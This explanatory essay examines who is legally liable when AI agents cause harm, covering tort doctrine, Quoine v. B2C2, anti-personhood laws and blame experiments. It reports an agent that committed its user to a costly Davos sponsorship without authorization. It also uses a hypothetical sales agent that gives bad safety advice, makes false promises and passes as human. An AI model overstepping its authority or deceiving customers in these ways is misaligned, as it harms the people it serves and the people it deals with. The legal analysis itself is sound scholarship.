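Negligence law has a different limit, foreseeability, which generally confines liability to the kinds of harm a reasonable person could have anticipated. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce, and a user cannot predict every step an agent will take. Other scholars answer that courts can ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. The furniture chain could have predicted that a language model would sometimes give bad safety advice, even though it could not have predicted that Anna, its sales agent, would tell a particular parent that a tall wardrobe doesn't need a wall bracket.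 Yao accepts that this establishes a duty to take care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault among the developer, the deployer and the user.

A deployer could also compare its agent to an employee who strayed from the job. Employers are liable for harm that employees cause within the scope of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. They are generally not liable when an employee is on a "frolic", such as taking the delivery van to visit a friend in another town. Yao applies the same idea to agents that drift away from anything a person authorized.

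The boundary can be hard to find, as Yao shows with an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorized the agent to seek access to the event but not to commit him to a large payment. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

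The comparison with a frolic works less well for software than for people, because the victim of a drifting agent can't sue the agent as they could an employee, and so needs a company to sue. Yao therefore combines the doctrine with strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful.

The deployer may also be at fault itself. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) explain that a principal (the person or company an agent acts for) can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. If the chain gave Anna the power to promise refunds and never read Anna's conversations, it could be liable for that lack of supervision even if a court decided that Anna had gone beyond its job.

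### Whose knowledge counts

A similar problem arises in contract law when one side makes a mistake and the other side's software accepts the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) addressed this in Quoine v. B2C2.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. A B2C2 programmer, Boonen, had set the software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, if the exchange had almost no other orders. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make necessary changes to some of its systems, and almost all the other orders disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's.

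Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 had seen the trades before they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to consider.

The Singapore Court of Appeal looked at the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether, when he set the price, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. It also counted anything he or B2C2 learned between then and the trades, a longer period than the lower court had considered, as the law firm WongPartnership notes in *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. The defense failed because Boonen had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and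 would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know about the mistake.

Looking to the programmer made sense because the software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that such a program generally does only what its programmer told it to do. But nobody decides in advance what a conversational agent built on a language model will answer.

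Suppose a customer haggling over a $2,000 sofa types an extra zero, and Anna accepts $20,000. A human clerk would notice, and a court could cancel the sale because the clerk knew about the mistake. If only human knowledge counts, the chain could say that nobody there knew. It would lose that argument if its managers had seen similar orders and ignored them, because the Singapore court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge. Otherwise, the chain might be better off than if a person had made the sale.

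This would be a real attribution effect, but it would come from having no person in the conversation, so the chain could make the same argument if Anna sounded like a machine.

### Holding the deployer to an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin would hold deployers to objective standards such as reasonable care, and would also let courts presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In Anna's sofa sale, a court using an objective standard could ask whether a reasonable seller would have checked a price ten times higher than the listed one.

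They also explain why software should not be protected by laws that require proof of intent. Defamation law makes it hard for public figures to win because people who feared being sued over an honest mistake might stop speaking about public affairs. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. They would treat a language model's false statement like a product defect and ask whether the model's designers took reasonable steps to prevent it.

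In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) prefer a more flexible test, which uses five factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They argue that intent in law has always been partly a tool for assigning responsibility, since courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

| Factor | What strengthens the case | How it might apply to Anna |
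|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its own methods | Anna decides which discount to offer |
| Persistence | It adapts and keeps pursuing a goal | Anna tries another argument after a refusal |
| Reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Anna has a photograph and a warm manner |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | The chain can't explain a false promise |
| Setting | The stakes are high or users are vulnerable | Anna offers credit to customers in debt |

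A court that found Anna's conduct intentional would still hold a company or person responsible for it. Gervais and Nay compare this responsibility to an employer's responsibility for staff. They would divide it among developers, deployers, users, and the companies that build the agent into a workflow, according to what each controlled. They argue that when courts treat an agent's behavior as legally meaningless, each of these parties can blame the agent's autonomy.

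Of the factors, reliance depends most on human likeness, and it counts against the deployer. If a company gives its agent a face and a sympathetic manner so that customers will trust it, the company can hardly claim that their trust was unforeseeable. Reliance also matters in ordinary law, since Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to believe the chatbot.

The test would be harder for companies to plan around than a fixed definition, but also harder to predict. The same conduct by an agent could count as intentional in a civil suit over harm but not in a criminal case. Gervais and Nay consider this variability an advantage. The test would also give a cautious company a reason to make its agent less warm, even if the warmth was harmless.

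### Laws that bar the excuse

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill that added this rule, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect in January 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and Moffatt was its only example of a defendant trying it. The law was therefore mainly preventive. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

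The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that California's AB 316 might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). A defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

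If a wardrobe falls on a child after Anna gives bad advice, the chain can't defend itself by saying that Anna acted alone. It can argue that the parent never saw the advice, that the vendor had changed the model overnight without warning, or that nobody could have anticipated such an answer. The last argument is close to the banned claim that Anna acted alone, and judges will have to decide when a company that stresses its agent's unpredictability is really blaming the agent.

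Utah's 2024 bar on blaming generative AI extends to violations that someone merely used the AI to help commit (Utah Code, 2024). But it applies only to laws that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not settle an ordinary negligence suit. Like Utah's disclosure duty, it covers only unscripted agents. The excuse is most tempting with these agents, because a person wrote what a scripted agent says.

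The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely.

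The directive has less effect on deployers. A furniture chain that only rented Anna would usually face claims under other national laws, unless it had substantially modified the agent or presented itself as the manufacturer. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped a European passenger in Moffatt's position.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can generally handle harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, its reasoning starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot be liable.

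### If an AI could be a legal person

An entity with legal personality can have rights and duties of its own. Corporations have it, which is why a shareholder usually doesn't have to pay a company's debts. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". Supporters of limited personhood argue that it could settle questions of responsibility that existing law handles unevenly.

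Making an agent a legal person could also shield its deployer from liability. Suppose Anna were a legal person with $50,000 in its account, and the law made Anna alone responsible for what it told customers. If Anna misled 2,000 of them and each lost $650, their claims would total $1.3 million, but they could collect an average of only $25 each. The chain would keep whatever it had earned from the sales.

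Legislators could avoid this by requiring insurance or by making the deployer liable as well. But if the deployer remains fully liable, victims gain little from the right to sue its software too. Gervais and Nay oppose AI personhood partly because it could move blame away from people with real control, and because an AI system can turn into "different" persons, which would make it hard to pursue.

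Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that excludes AI, software and machines from the legal definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

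Liability was only one of the motives for these bills. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The sponsor of an Ohio bill wants courts to blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Tennessee's sponsors instead talked about human dignity, chatbots running for office and people who had become attached to AI companions (Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). A Washington State bill, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, would deny personhood to both AI and the weather.

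Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, objects that these laws settle the question permanently while the science of AI consciousness is still changing. He suggests letting them expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The ban on shifting liability would stay in place for now, and companies would still have no AI person to blame.

The bans leave open another way to shift blame because they don't affect ordinary companies, which are already legal persons. Gervais and Nay point out that in several states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A business could give its agent to a subsidiary with little money and let the subsidiary face the lawsuits. Ohio's bill would partly prevent this by prohibiting AI systems from holding leadership positions in a business, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's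 *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). But a human could serve as the subsidiary's director instead, and the subsidiary would protect its owner just as well if it used recorded messages rather than a humanlike agent.

Contracts can also move the cost. Gabison and Xian expect AI providers and their customers to use them to divide liability, since a provider can't anticipate every use of its product. If Anna's vendor promises to reimburse the chain, the chain pays less, but the injured customer can still sue it. The vendor would also have to charge enough to cover the claims, which would return much of the cost to businesses like the chain.

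### Whom people blame

Even if the law keeps the deployer responsible, customers could still blame a humanlike agent and never complain to the company. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested parts of this idea.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments on how people react when a brand's error causes harm. People judged the brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, made the error. They thought an algorithm was less able to plan and act, and so less responsible for the harm. But they judged the brand more harshly when the algorithm had humanlike features, when it used machine learning, or when its task involved interacting with customers.

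A conversational sales agent usually has all three of these characteristics, so its deployer should expect little of the leniency that people show toward a plain algorithm. Human likeness made things worse for the company here, while the attribution effect requires it to make things better.

Crolic and colleagues (2022) found a similar drawback in *Blame the Bot*, which combined records of real chats at an international telecommunications company with four experiments. Customers who were already angry when the chat began were less satisfied with a humanlike chatbot than with a plainer one, thought less of the company, and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. Customers expected more of the humanlike chatbot, and the angry ones reacted badly when it fell short. Customers with a complaint are more likely to be angry and more likely to sue.

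*It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (Joo, 2024) found some support for the attribution effect. Across three studies, participants read about real cases of wrongdoing that involved AI, such as software that gave photographs racist labels. Some read a version that gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. Participants who thought the AI had a more humanlike mind blamed it more. When they had to divide the blame among the AI and the people and organizations involved, they also gave the company a smaller share. But when they rated each one separately, they blamed the company just as much as other participants did.

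Human likeness can reduce blame when the machine is not at fault. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some had a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice, and others had one that drove the same way but lacked these features. After a crash that another driver had clearly caused, people blamed the humanlike car less. They had also trusted it more during the drive.

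### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask about blame. The invented ratings below are out of 10, and the last column shows the company's share of the total.

| Agent | Blame on the agent | Blame on the company | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly a machine | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Humanlike | 6 | 8 | 57% |

People are just as angry at the company in both cases, but its share of the blame falls because they also blame something else. A customer's decision to cancel or hire a lawyer probably depends on how angry they are at the company, and Joo's results show no benefit to the deployer on that measure.

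Shares matter more in court, where jurors may have to divide fault by percentage. An AI is not a legal person, so jurors should not be able to assign it a share, and the company can't reduce its own share by blaming the agent. If an AI were a legal person, jurors might assign it a share. With $100,000 in damages and the shares in the table, the company would pay $80,000 if its agent was plainly a machine and about $57,000 if it was humanlike. The law would then directly reward human likeness by about $23,000. Some courts let a victim collect the full amount from any one responsible party, which would remove the reward.

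The experiments also involve different kinds of failure. The crash in the simulator was another driver's fault, so people who trusted the car had no reason to blame it. The angry telecommunications customers wanted help and didn't get it, and a humanlike chatbot had led them to expect more. The wardrobe advice is closer to the chatbot case, because the agent itself has failed.

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions to a written story or a short simulation, and none counted lawsuits. Participants usually knew the AI was AI, so the experiments provide little evidence about an agent that passes as human. A customer who never discovers the truth will treat the agent's mistake as an employee's, and in Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments people judged a brand more harshly for a human error than for an algorithm's. Customers who learn they were deceived may be angry about that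 as well as the mistake. To measure these effects, researchers could have the same agent make the same costly mistake with everyone, let only some customers believe they were dealing with an employee, and count how many in each group demanded their money back.
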